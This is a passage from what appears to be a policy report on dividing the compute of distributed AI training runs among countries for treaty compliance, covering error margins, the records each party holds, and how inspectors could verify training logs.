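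Rental contracts and purchase records can supply N and H, but U has to come from the job itself. If a poor connection had held C's U to only 20 percent, C would still have supplied 25 percent of the chip-hours but only 14 percent of the compute. The Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, so A's 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be as much as 1.17 × 10²⁶, and it would be unclear whether A had exceeded a location rule's limit of 10²⁶. The total of 2 × 10²⁶ would be over the limit even if the true figure were 30 percent lower.

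| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contracts and invoices | Who paid for which chips, and when | The developer and the cloud company | Whether the chips ran this job |
| Chip register | Type, number and location of chips | Governments, if a treaty requires it | What the chips computed |
| Job logs | Which machines worked on a job, and for how long | The developer, sometimes the data center's operator | The machines' owners |
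| Training logs | Steps and tokens for each worker | The developer or coordinator | Often the worker's location |
| Public ledger | Accounts that contributed in each round | Anyone can read it | Names and countries |
| Network and storage records | Internet addresses and the amount of data sent | Cloud and network companies | What the data contained |

Training logs are the best basis for the division because they record work that went into the model. A developer that records each worker's tokens, as Decoupled DiLoCo's synchronizer does, could apply the 6ND formula to each worker and add up the results by country. For INTELLECT-1, whose machines were alike, simply counting the rounds each one completed would give a good approximation.

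Developers could falsify these logs, especially if an honest report would put them over a limit. Inspectors could compare the logs with data center operators' records. They could also repeat some of the work, a method Scher and colleagues list. This is easier to do across borders when workers synchronize rarely, because each one computes alone between exchanges. To check one round by one INTELLECT-1 machine, an inspector would need its starting parameters, its optimizer's records, its data and a similar machine for about 38 minutes, but not access to the machines in other countries. Even if the developer was honest, the inspector's results might differ slightly from the original ones, so the inspector would have to allow a small tolerance.

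Records are easiest to collect, but also hardest to check, when one company owns the data centers and trains the model. Google trained Gemini Ultra in its own data centers, so there may be no outside landlord with a contract or an invoice to check Google's records against. An offshore run leaves records on both sides of the border. The landlord has the contract and records of electricity use and traffic volume, while the tenant has the job and training logs. Each government could obtain half of the evidence under its own law, and the treaty would have to require them to share it.

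Prime Intellect was unusually well placed to divide INTELLECT-1 among states, because contributors rented their machines through its platform and it probably held both the training logs and the rental records. For Covenant-72B, an investigator would have to combine Bittensor's ledger with records from Cloudflare and, probably, from several commercial data centers. The treaty would also need a rule for contributions that Covenant AI's validator rejected, since the peers' chips had still done the work.
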